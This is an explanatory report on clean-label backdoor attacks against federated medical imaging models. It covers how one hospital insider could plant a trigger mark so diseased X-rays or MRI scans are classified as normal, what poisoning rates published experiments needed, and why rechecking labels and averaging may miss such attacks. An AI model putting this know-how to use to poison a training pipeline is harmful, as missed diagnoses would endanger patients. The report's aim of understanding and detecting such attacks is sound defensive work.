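# Detecting clean-label backdoors from a single participant in federated clinical model training

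## How hospitals train a model together, and what a backdoor is

In federated learning, several sites train one machine-learning model together by sending model changes, not data, to a coordinating server. In medicine, a site is a hospital or health system, and the model might read chest X-rays, outline lesions on brain scans or predict complications from health records. Hospitals use federated learning because privacy rules make it hard to copy patient records into one place, and a single hospital often sees too few patients with a given condition to train a good model alone. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses cancer as an example: the United States had more than two million new cases in 2025, but California, the state with the most, had only about a tenth of them.

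Because each hospital keeps its data to itself, neither the other hospitals nor the server can see what it trains on. Someone who can alter one hospital's training data can therefore try to plant a backdoor, so that the model learns to err in a chosen way when a particular feature is present but otherwise works normally. The altered cases may have correct labels, in which case checking the labels would not reveal them.

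### One round of training

Suppose several hospitals want a model that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "diseased". The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts over many rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. The server chooses which sites will take part, then sends them the current parameters and a training program. Each site runs the program on its own cases. The server collects and combines the results, then uses them to update the shared model for the next round.

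Most of the training happens inside the hospital. The program gives the model a small batch of X-rays, compares its outputs with the labels in the hospital's files, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. A hospital that goes through 20,000 X-rays five times in batches of 50 makes 2,000 adjustments before it reports back. It sends only the final parameters or, equivalently, its update, which is the difference between the final parameters and the ones it received.

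To combine the results, the server usually applies federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced together with the name "federated learning". The new shared model is an average of the sites' models, weighted by their numbers of training cases:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

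Here *t* is the round number, and *w* with the subscript *t*+1 stands for the shared model's parameters after round *t*. *K* is the number of sites in the round, and *k* is the index of a site. The *w* with a superscript *k* stands for site *k*'s parameters after training on its own data. Site *k* has *n_k* training cases, and *N* is the total over all *K* sites, so the fractions *n_k*/*N* add up to one.

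In an invented example, three hospitals hold 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 films, so their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After local training, one parameter is 0.40 in the first hospital's model, 0.50 in the second's and 0.10 in the third's. The server computes 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 and sets the shared parameter to 0.37. It does the same for every other parameter, and a neural network may have millions. Because the weights add up to one, the server would get the same result by adding the weighted average of the three updates to the old shared model. Each hospital's share of the films therefore sets the weight given to what its copy of the model learned, whether or not that is correct.

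Every round begins with the server sending all sites the same model, because averaging works better when networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average of two networks was very poor if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

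An update contains no patient records, but it can reveal some of their content. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a text-prediction model in which the non-zero entries of a phone's update would reveal which words its owner had recently typed. Some federations therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the sites' updates. In its simplest form, each pair of sites agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates. FedAvg still works because it needs only sums. However, the server can no longer inspect any one hospital's update. Newer designs keep this restriction, and *DisAgg* (2026) still guarantees that the server learns only the total.

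### Why a federation of hospitals is unlike one of phones

McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, and much of the later research keeps to that setting. Avent and colleagues compare federations of phones with federations of organisations. A phone federation may include up to ten billion devices, perhaps 50 to 5,000 of which take part in a given round. Each device will probably take part only once, the server cannot address it by name, and at least 5% of those chosen can be expected to drop out. A federation of organisations typically has between 2 and 100 members. They are almost always available, the server can address each by name, and each may join every round. Fred Hutch Cancer Center's *Cancer AI Alliance Unveils First Collaborative AI Platform for Cancer Research* (2025) announced the platform of an alliance that linked just four American cancer centres.

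If a hospital's contribution looks odd, a defender can call the hospital and have someone inspect its data archive, which isn't possible with an anonymous phone. But repeated participation also helps an attacker, because a hospital that joins every round trains on the same altered cases each time, whereas a tampered phone would probably contribute only once.

Hospitals' data also differ for innocent reasons. X-ray machines from different makers produce films with different contrast and printed markings. One hospital serves an elderly rural population and another a young urban one. One department may record a suspected pneumonia as pneumonia while another waits for confirmation. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) lists demographics, medical conditions and data quality among the things that vary between hospitals. Records can vary even more than images. In Taiwan,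 the head of the health ministry's information department complained that hospitals use dozens of record systems without a common standard (聯合新聞網, *27家醫學中心年底完成病歷互通 明年3月前推雙重同意機制、加速AI醫療*, 2026).

Such differences make the shared model worse. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review from August 2026, still treats FedAvg as the baseline method but notes that its performance falls when data differ between sites. The differences also make attacks harder to detect. Ellrott and colleagues observe that systematic differences between sites, which statisticians call batch effects, can affect a shared model in much the same way as deliberate poisoning. An unusual update from one hospital is therefore weak evidence of an attack, since a new scanner could also cause it.

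Who runs the server varies. In Taiwan, it is the health ministry, which opened a national platform on 28 January 2026. Four lead hospitals connect a network of 16, patient records stay inside the hospitals, and a ministry server combines the trained parameters (聯合新聞網, *衛福部啟動跨國聯邦學習平台 強化智慧醫療效能*). By the launch, the ministry had completed a validation exercise with those hospitals, and it spoke of extending the platform to nearly 100 regional hospitals and eventually to every hospital in the country (林, 2026, *衛福部拚AI模式開發！啟用「跨國聯邦學習平台」 促成台泰合作*). A link with Mahidol University in Thailand is meant to let each country validate the other's models.

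In Germany, a company can do the same job. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026), a company announcement from October, describes a service in which hospitals train locally and send their parameters to a cloud in Germany run by Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems. The AI firm Apheris combines them there into a shared model. Apheris says that a healthcare network of its own connects several hospitals and covers more than 50,000 patients, though the company is the only source for that figure. Single projects can be far smaller. A 2025 feasibility study mentioned in the same announcement used 512 MRI cases from three institutions to outline multiple sclerosis lesions.

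### What a backdoor does

If the chest X-ray model had a backdoor, it would still do well on ordinary films, but it would classify a film of a diseased chest as "normal" whenever the film had a certain small mark on it. The mark is the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor. "Normal" is the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to output when the trigger is present. A patient whose film has the mark, whether by chance or because someone added it, may go home untreated.

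*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes triggers that range from a few changed pixels to alterations that people cannot perceive. In a model that uses health records, a particular pattern of missing laboratory values could serve as the trigger.

The attack success rate measures how well a backdoor works. It is the share of triggered cases from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If the target class is "normal" and the model gives that label to 180 of 200 marked films of diseased chests, the rate is 90 per cent. The rate excludes marked films of healthy chests, because "normal" is the right label for them with or without a backdoor. Every model misses some disease, so the tester should also check how many of the same 200 films the model labels normal without the mark.

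Clean accuracy is the share of cases without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. If the model sorts 930 of 1,000 unmarked films correctly, its clean accuracy is 93 per cent. If a sound model would have scored about the same, nobody could detect the backdoor from that figure.

The combination of high accuracy on clean data and a failure chosen by the attacker goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper describes a classifier of American street signs that identified stop signs as speed limits when a special sticker was on them. The network still matched the best available systems on the user's own training and validation images. The backdoor could also survive retraining. After the network was retrained for another task, its accuracy fell by 25 per cent on average when the trigger was present. This attacker had an easier position than a hospital in a federation,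 because the victim had handed over the entire training process, while a hospital supplies only one part of an average.

Not all poisoning works this way. Ellrott and colleagues describe poisoned models as less confident, less general and worse overall, and they advise federations to watch for changes in overall performance and match them to the sites that supplied data. This is sensible advice against a participant who damages the model, whether maliciously or carelessly. But a successful backdoor leaves overall performance unchanged, so a federation that followed this advice could miss one for years.

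### The attacker assumed here

This report assumes a narrow threat in which one site, or an insider there, alters that site's own training data. The training program then runs as agreed, the server combines the results honestly, and all the other sites are honest. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) gave the general reason to worry about a lone participant, which is that federated learning is designed so that nobody else can see a participant's data or training.

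The attacker may be the hospital itself or somebody inside it, and this affects how far others can rely on the hospital's own audit. A technician or contractor who can write to the image archive may act without the hospital's knowledge, and then the hospital has good reason to search its data and report what it finds. If the hospital itself is dishonest, its audit is of little use unless others can check it.

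It is easier to assume the server is honest in some federations than in others. A ministry or outside company that runs the server has no training data of its own to tamper with. But *Federated learning frameworks*, a 2026 study of such systems in biomedical research, notes that one of the participating sites can also host the server. An attacker at that site might then control both the suspect data and the server meant to detect tampering, and checks that rely on the server would lose most of their effectiveness.

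None of the works named above reports an attack of this kind on a working clinical federation. Ellrott and colleagues advise federations to write a response plan for poisoning, including a way to roll the model back to an earlier version, but cite no incident that prompted the advice. The lack of a known case is little reassurance, because a backdoor shows only on cases that carry the trigger. A radiologist who came across one would see a single misread film, which every model produces occasionally.

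## What makes a backdoor clean-label

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to training cases that belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so every altered case is correctly labeled. In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to cases from other classes and falsely labels them as the target class. For example, to make a model classify X-rays with the trigger as normal, a clean-label attacker adds the trigger to X-rays of healthy chests, while a dirty-label attacker adds it to X-rays of diseased chests and labels them normal.

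Researchers differ slightly on what makes a label correct. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a label as clean if the attacker has not changed it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) sets a stricter condition, that every altered case must look correctly labelled to a human. An image of a healthy lung that is still labelled healthy, but has been altered so heavily that it no longer looks healthy, meets only the first definition. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, heavier alterations made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible. The stricter condition suits hospitals better, because a hospital checks a label by having a radiologist look at the film again.

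### Ten X-rays under five attacks

Suppose a hospital holds ten correctly labeled chest X-rays. Films 1 to 5 show healthy chests, and films 6 to 10 show diseased ones. Only films 6 and 7 show a pacemaker. An attacker who wants a model to classify diseased chests as healthy could do any of the following.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | False labels | What the model then gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
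| Clean-label backdoor | Adds a mark to films 1 and 2 | 0 | Diseased chests with the mark |
| Dirty-label backdoor | Adds a mark to films 6 and 7 and relabels them "normal" | 2 | Diseased chests with the mark |
| Label flipping | Relabels films 6 and 7 "normal", with no trigger in mind | 2 | Diseased chests in general, somewhat more often |
| Clean-label poisoning aimed at one test case | Makes faint changes to films 1 and 2 | 0 | One particular patient's film |
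| Clean-image backdoor | Relabels films 6 and 7 "normal" because they show a pacemaker | 2 | Diseased chests with a pacemaker |

The term "clean-label" comes from poisoning aimed at particular test cases, which Tsipras and colleagues distinguish from their own work on backdoors. In that kind of poisoning, the attacker must choose in advance which film the model should misread, and the attack doesn't carry over to other patients' films. A backdoor works on any film that has the trigger, including films of patients unknown to the attacker.

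Clean-image backdoors have a similar name but rely on false labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) considers a company that sends its images to an outside firm for labelling. The firm cannot alter the images, but it can falsify labels according to a feature that some images already have. If it gives every photograph taken on a cloudy day the same label, the model may learn that clouds indicate that class. A careful second reading of the images would expose the false labels. It would not expose a clean-label backdoor, which alters the images but keeps their labels correct.

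### How the model learns the trigger

Training teaches a model to use any feature that helps predict the label, whether it lies in the lung or in the corner of the film. Suppose a hospital contributes 10,000 films, half of them normal, and an insider puts a mark on 200 of the normal ones. All of the marked films are then normal, compared with 49 per cent of the unmarked ones, so the mark becomes evidence for "normal". Marked films that showed disease would weaken this association, but the attacker has marked none.

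The model can easily ignore this evidence, however, because the image already shows that the chest is healthy. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the same explanation for text. The content of an altered case already fits its label, so the model can predict the label with little reliance on the trigger.

A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, a training film pushes up the model's score for the recorded label with a strength of

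$$1 - p$$

where *p* is the probability that the model already gives to that label. Take a model that has learned to read chests fairly well. It gives a healthy film a 0.98 probability of being normal, so a marked healthy film pushes with a strength of 0.02. It gives a diseased film only a 0.02 probability of being normal. If a dirty-label attacker marks that film and calls it normal, it pushes with a strength of 0.98, which is 49 times as much. The only features that can explain such a film's label are the ones the attacker added.

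A weakly learned trigger will not change every answer. A simple model might add up the evidence in a chest X-ray and answer "normal" if the total is above zero. If an obviously diseased chest scores −4, a trigger mark worth +1 raises the score to −3, and the model still answers "diseased". If a chest with faint signs of disease scores −0.5, the same mark raises the score to +0.5, and the model answers "normal". Real networks combine features in more complicated ways, but a half-learned backdoor could plausibly cause its first missed diagnoses in subtle cases, where they would not seem unusual.

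Experiments confirm that backdoor attacks are less effective when the altered images keep their correct labels. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, tested the same triggers with false (dirty) and correct (clean) labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, altering 25 of the 50,000 training images each time. Switching from dirty to clean labels cut one trigger's attack success rate from 88 to 2.6 per cent and another's from 78 to 1.4 per cent. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, compared several attacks on the same photographs at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. Two dirty-label attacks cut the model's accuracy on triggered images to 13 and 11 per cent, while two clean-label attacks left it at 42 and 72 per cent.

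An attacker can compensate by altering more cases, but the model then becomes less accurate on unaltered cases of the target class. Tsipras and colleagues found that adding a trigger to a quarter of the target class gave a success rate above 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes. Zeng and colleagues could push three older clean-label attacks above 90 per cent by altering 70 per cent of the target class, but accuracy on untouched images of that class fell from 94 to about 85 per cent, while every other class stayed above 89. When Tsipras and colleagues altered the whole class, the model relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified the entire class without it. In a hospital, that model would report disease in healthy patients whose films lacked the trigger, and the false alarms would soon draw complaints.

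More refined attacks avoid this by making the trigger more useful to the model than the image's own content. Tsipras and colleagues tracked the model's errors on the altered images during training. The model classified these images correctly with the trigger but did badly on them without it. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was good, so it had learned the altered images mainly by their trigger.

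### Why rechecking the labels finds nothing

To make the model read disease as normal, a clean-label attacker needs films that truly are normal, and most hospitals have plenty. If the hospital became suspicious and asked a radiologist to reread all 200 marked films, the radiologist would find 200 healthy chests correctly labeled "normal". Rereading the whole archive would probably turn up some ordinary labeling mistakes, but correcting them all would not weaken the backdoor.

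Poisoned examples are much easier for a reviewer to find when their labels are false. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted photographs and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned with false labels. The images whose recorded labels were assigned the lowest probability came first. The first 300 included about 20 poisoned images, many of them plainly mislabelled, whereas a random sample of 300 would have contained fewer than one on average. The method works because a false label contradicts the image, which does not happen in a clean-label attack.

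A radiologist might still notice the mark if it is visible, but one marked film of a healthy chest is unremarkable because X-rays carry various letters and symbols. The mark is suspicious because it never appears on a diseased chest, which a reviewer can't see by judging films one at a time. The reviewer would have to group films by their markings and compare the labels, which isn't part of label review.

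### How few cases an attack needs

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker alters. In clean-label attacks, the share of the target class that is altered also matters, because all the altered cases come from that class. The table gives results for three attacks, with the 2019 figure from Tsipras and colleagues, the 2022 figures from Zeng and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026).

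| Year | Photographs | Altered images | Share of training set | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 75 | 0.15% | 1.5% | Over 50% for half the classes |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| 2022 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 85.8% |
| 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| 2026 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.4% |
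| 2026 | CelebA-8 (faces, 8 classes) | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 100% |
| 2026 | IN-100 (100 classes) | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.8% |

Yang and colleagues found that clean accuracy on all four of their datasets was within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's, so it gave almost no sign of the backdoor. The unpoisoned models assigned at most 5.2 per cent of triggered images to the target class, so the high success rates came from the poisoning rather than an existing weakness. On CIFAR-10, altering a single image gave a success rate of 74 per cent. Zeng and colleagues needed only three of the 12,454 images in a collection of celebrity faces.

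The success rates in the table count only images from outside the target class, but the formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues includes the target class too. If the target class is "normal" and half the test films are normal, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 50 per cent under that formula.

The newer attacks also require less knowledge. Tsipras and colleagues mostly assumed an attacker with access to the whole range of data. Zeng and colleagues needed only examples of the target class and some public images, while Yang and colleagues needed only the target-class images that they altered. This matters in a federation because a hospital insider has access to such images and would not need to see any other hospital's data.

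It's much less certain that twenty films would be enough in a hospital. None of these datasets is medical, and CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. IN-100 images measure 224 by 224 pixels, a size to which researchers often shrink X-rays. IN-100 was also the hardest case for the 2026 attack, which had to alter 520 images, or 40 per cent of the target class, to reach a success rate of 84 per cent. With 460 altered images, the rate dropped to 59 per cent. The attack was also less successful against two transformers, a newer family of networks, reaching only 36 and 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 20 altered images. Medical developers often start from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, but this offered no protection in the IN-100 tests, where the attack succeeded 79 to 85 per cent of the time against three such networks.

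Small changes in test conditions can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. When Yang and colleagues reran the 2022 attack on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 97 per cent originally reported. The rerun used slightly fewer images and fainter alterations, and did not strengthen the trigger at test time as the original had. Neither figure is therefore a reliable forecast for a hospital's own model. All these experiments also trained a single model on a single dataset, whereas in a federation the other hospitals' models dilute what one site's model has learned.

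### Natural shortcuts

Some innocent data closely resemble a clean-label attack. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. X-rays taken after treatment show the drain, so in a training set it will appear mostly on films correctly labelled "pneumothorax". A model could learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It would then report a pneumothorax in anyone with a drain and miss the condition in patients who had not yet received one.

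The drain meets every part of the definition of a clean-label backdoor except that there is no attacker. A distinct feature appears on correctly labelled cases from one class, and the model predicts that class when the feature is present. Without an attacker, the drain is a natural shortcut, a feature of the data that predicts the label without being the disease. But nobody could tell from the images and labels alone that no attacker was involved.

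Markings that identify a hospital can have the same effect. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a health care network in Indiana. A neural network correctly identified the source of 99.95 per cent of the NIH X-rays and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays. The markers that distinguish a patient's left side from the right were among the features that revealed the source.

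Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia, because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed it, against 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gave 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

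To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new films from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one of them, the model did better on the training hospitals' films but not in Indiana, because it had learned to use the hospital as evidence of pneumonia.

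A hospital marking is a weaker case than the drain, because it appears on sick and healthy patients alike and only shifts the odds of disease. But a federation joins hospitals with very different patients, so such shortcuts can arise even when every member is honest. If one member's patients are mostly healthy people from a screening programme, the model may learn to associate that member's usual film marking with "normal". An investigator who later found this behaviour would have reason to suspect a backdoor, even though nobody had planted one.

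### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. A trigger is a feature of the data like any other. Each image either has it or lacks it, just as each image either has cat ears or lacks them.
2. Untouched data already contain features that work as triggers. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other animals makes the answer "deer" more likely.
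3. An attacker can choose a trigger that could plausibly have occurred naturally. The researchers added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to pictures of other things.
4. The same collection of cats in hats could therefore come from an attacker or from owners who like to dress up their cats. A detector that receives only the collection must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.
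5. Classical statistics can detect planted data because it assumes a known shape for the honest data, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

Every backdoor detector therefore depends on some assumption about the honest data or the attack, and can fail when that assumption is false. Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions throughout existing defences. Some methods assume that poisoned images look unusual in the network's internal calculations, others that the trigger is small. One successful method assumes that poisoned cases do not improve the model's performance on clean ones. This may not hold for a clean-label attack, because a marked film of a healthy chest still helps the model learn what healthy chests look like.

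The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which the hat experiment only partly supports. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs and called the results at least somewhat realistic, so an alert viewer might have spotted some of them. They suggest that more careful editing would solve this, which seems likely. But the logic of the step doesn't depend on the quality of the hats, because if two histories can produce the same dataset, no one can tell from the dataset alone which one happened.

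Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature φ as

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Here *g* is the average margin by which the model favours the recorded label on cases that have the feature but were not in its training data, and *k* is the number of training cases with the feature. The feature's strength is how much one more such training case adds to *g*. For example, one more picture of a rare dog breed helps the model considerably with that breed, while one more picture with some sky in it changes very little. Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature is reasonable in practice, because any stronger feature would make a better trigger and the defender should worry about it first.

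They tested the assumption in eight experiments on CIFAR-10, four of them with clean labels. For each, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, used the results to estimate the trigger's strength, and checked whether the estimates separated the poisoned images from the rest. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, seven experiments scored between 97 and 99.9. The eighth, a dirty-label attack with many poisoned images, scored 61. Even half the data contained so many triggered images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30 per cent of the data instead raised the score to 99.3. These checks relied on knowing which images were poisoned, which a defender does not know, and few hospitals could train 100,000 models. In hospital images, the strongest feature might also be something legitimate, such as a chest drain,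 rather than a trigger.

### What a hospital can assume

Besides the images themselves, a hospital has medical knowledge and records of how each image was produced. These make two further assumptions reasonable. The first is that a feature with no bearing on the disease should not change the diagnosis. If adding a small mark to the corner of films of diseased chests changes the model's answers to "normal", the model is wrong. The defender can conclude this without knowing who put the mark in the training data, and should repair the model whoever it was.

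The other assumption is that a natural feature has a cause that someone can trace outside the image. A patient with a chest drain should have a procedure note and a date of insertion. A marking from a particular X-ray machine should appear on all the films from that machine, whatever the diagnosis. If a mark appears on the films of 200 healthy patients who share no machine, department or period, and never on a sick patient's film, an innocent explanation becomes less likely. This is only a reason to investigate, because records have gaps and the pattern could be a coincidence.

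Both assumptions are weaker for health records. Doctors often skip a blood test because the patient looks well, so a missing result can be real evidence of good health, and a sound model may be right to use it. A prediction that changes with the pattern of missing values would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor, and the hospital would have to check whether its doctors really order tests that way.

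## How much one hospital can change the shared model

The clean-label attacks described so far did not have to survive averaging with the models of honest hospitals. Averaging can protect a federation because one hospital may have a small weight and be able to change the shared model only slightly. A backdoor that starts out so weak may then fade as the honest hospitals continue training. However, none of this holds for every federation.

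### The weight and the update

In a federation of 20 hospitals with equal numbers of cases, each hospital has a weight of 5 per cent. Many clinical federations are smaller. With equal case numbers, each of the four centres in the Cancer AI Alliance would have a weight of 25 per cent, and the largest hospital in the earlier FedAvg example had 50 per cent. The weights are usually based on case counts that the sites report themselves, so a federation should check that the counts are plausible.

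The server multiplies each hospital's update by that hospital's weight, so a hospital's effect on the shared model depends on the size of its update as well as its weight. If a hospital with a 5 per cent weight changes a parameter by 0.2 and no other hospital changes it, the shared parameter changes by 0.01. If the hospital changes it by 2 instead, the shared parameter changes by 0.1, the same as if a hospital with a 50 per cent weight had changed it by 0.2.

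An attacker who controls the update itself can enlarge it enough to cancel the averaging, which researchers call model poisoning. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tested this on small photographs as part of a review of backdoors planted by several participants. Even an attacker who sent only one enlarged update had an attack success rate of at least 90 per cent.

The insider assumed here can alter the hospital's training data but not the model update it sends. This attack, called data poisoning, works only if ordinary training picks up the trigger. It requires only access to the hospital's archive, and the resulting update need not be unusually large. But it is weaker than altering the update directly, so results for enlarged updates exaggerate what an insider could do with data alone.

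### What honest training does to a trigger

The honest hospitals have no cases containing the trigger, so their updates may not correct how the model responds to it. The argument from averaging also depends on that correction.

The simple model that adds up evidence for "normal" shows why. Let one parameter, θ, set how much a small mark in the corner adds. For a single film, the slope that training uses to adjust this parameter is

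$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = (p - y)\,x$$

Here *L* is the cross-entropy error, *p* is the probability the model gives to "normal", *y* is 1 if the film's label is "normal" and 0 if it isn't, and *x* is 1 if the film has the mark and 0 if it doesn't. At an honest hospital *x* is 0 for every film, so the slope is also 0. Training there doesn't change the parameter for the mark from the value the attacker gave it, no matter how many films the hospital uses.

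Weight decay, which many training programs use, can still weaken the trigger. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each adjustment, regardless of the data, but the effect is modest. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained a federated model on medical images with fairly ordinary settings, under which 2,000 adjustments would shrink an unused parameter by about 3 per cent.

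A neural network also has no parameter dedicated to the trigger. It recognises the mark with parameters it uses for ribs and lung markings too, and honest training continually changes those parameters. This could weaken the trigger by accident, but it isn't guaranteed to.

An honest hospital would counteract the trigger most strongly if the same mark happened to appear on its films of diseased chests. If the model gave such a film a 0.9 probability of being normal, the film would push against the trigger with a strength of 0.9, so even a few films could weaken it considerably. A mark that is common across the federation would therefore make a poor trigger, and a defender should worry more about features that occur at only one site.

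### A toy model

How much these effects matter over many rounds is easier to see with numbers. The following model is an invented illustration, not a measurement. Let *s* be the strength of the trigger in the shared model, from 0 for a model that ignores it to 1 for a model that has learned it fully. Each round changes the strength as follows:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + w\,c\,(1 - s_t) - (1 - w)\,d\,s_t$$

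The attacker's site has weight *w*, and its local training closes a fraction *c* of the gap between the backdoor's current strength and full strength. The other hospitals have the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, and their training removes a fraction *d* of the backdoor's current strength.

If honest training does not affect the trigger, a site with a weight of 5 per cent that closes half the gap to 100 per cent each round brings the shared model to 92 per cent after 100 rounds. In the first round, the site's own copy of the model goes from 0 to 50 per cent, and averaging reduces this to 2.5 per cent. In the second round, its copy starts from 2.5 per cent and reaches 51.25 per cent, which brings the average to 4.9 per cent.

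If honest training instead weakens the trigger by 5 per cent a round, its strength levels off near 34 per cent, where the loss each round equals what the attacker adds. The table shows the effect of changing other numbers.

| Site's weight | Share of the gap closed locally | Strength after 100 rounds, no erosion | Level reached with 5% erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 92% | 34% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 72% | 20% |
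| 25% | 50% | Almost 100% | 77% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 5% |

Without erosion, a smaller weight only delays the backdoor. The site with a weight of 2.5 per cent also reaches 92 per cent, but after 200 rounds. A smaller weight lowers the final level only if honest training erodes the backdoor, so the lasting protection from averaging depends on that erosion, which is the least certain part of the argument.

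The last row roughly represents a clean-label attack with a simple trigger, in which the correctly labelled cases have only a weak effect on the model. An attack with a more refined trigger would be closer to the first row.

A half-learned trigger changes only some answers, so its strength differs from its attack success rate. If the mark adds 5 to a film's score for "normal" at full strength, it adds 4.6 at 92 per cent, enough to outweigh the −4 of the obviously diseased chest in the earlier example. At 34 per cent it adds only 1.7, which isn't enough. In the toy model, averaging also combines learned behaviour in exact proportion, but in real networks it doesn't.

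### Experiments with medical images

The experiments closest to a clinical federation are in Coduri's (2025) master's thesis, *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*. The model sorted brain MRI scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour". Four simulated hospitals held 4,568 training images between them, and all four took part in each of 20 rounds of FedAvg. One malicious hospital put a small white square on 30, 60 or 90 per cent of its images and labelled all of the altered images "no tumour". Most of these images did show tumours, so this was largely a dirty-label attack.

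Coduri tested two networks, VGG-16 and the much smaller MobileNetV2, both pretrained on ordinary photographs. In the even split, each hospital had a quarter of the images and the same mix of tumours. In the uneven split, the mix varied between hospitals and the malicious hospital had 21 per cent of the images. The clean accuracy of the unattacked model is in brackets.

| Network | Split | Success, 30% / 60% / 90% of one site's images poisoned | Clean accuracy with one malicious site | Success with two malicious sites |
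|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Even | 34% / 44% / 29% | 82.5–92.1% (94.4%) | 99–100% |
| VGG-16 | Uneven | 19% / 18% / 19% | 85.5–91.6% (92.2%) | 99–100% |
| MobileNetV2 | Even | 59% / 69% / 41% | 96.3–97.9% (98.0%) | 93–97% |
| MobileNetV2 | Uneven | 45% / 53% / 47% | 97.6–98.3% (98.2%) | 88–90% |

Averaging clearly weakened the attack. When Coduri trained the same networks on a single pooled dataset, poisoning 10 per cent of the data gave a success rate of about 99 per cent or more. A lone site in the federation never came close to that rate, even when its poisoned images made up 22.5 per cent of all training data. In the toy model, a site with a quarter of the weight would reach 93 per cent strength in 20 rounds if nothing counteracted it. So either honest training weakened the trigger, or averaging four networks damaged what one of them had learned.

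The weakened attack would still be dangerous. In the uneven split, MobileNetV2 missed the tumour in about half of the marked scans, while its accuracy on clean scans stayed within 0.6 points of the unattacked model's.

The VGG-16 result for the uneven split is harder to interpret, because even an unattacked model misses some tumours. The unattacked network misclassified 7.8 per cent of the test scans. If all of these errors were missed tumours, it would have missed about 11 per cent of tumour scans without any trigger. Ordinary misses at that rate could account for more than half of the 18 to 19 per cent recorded as attack success.

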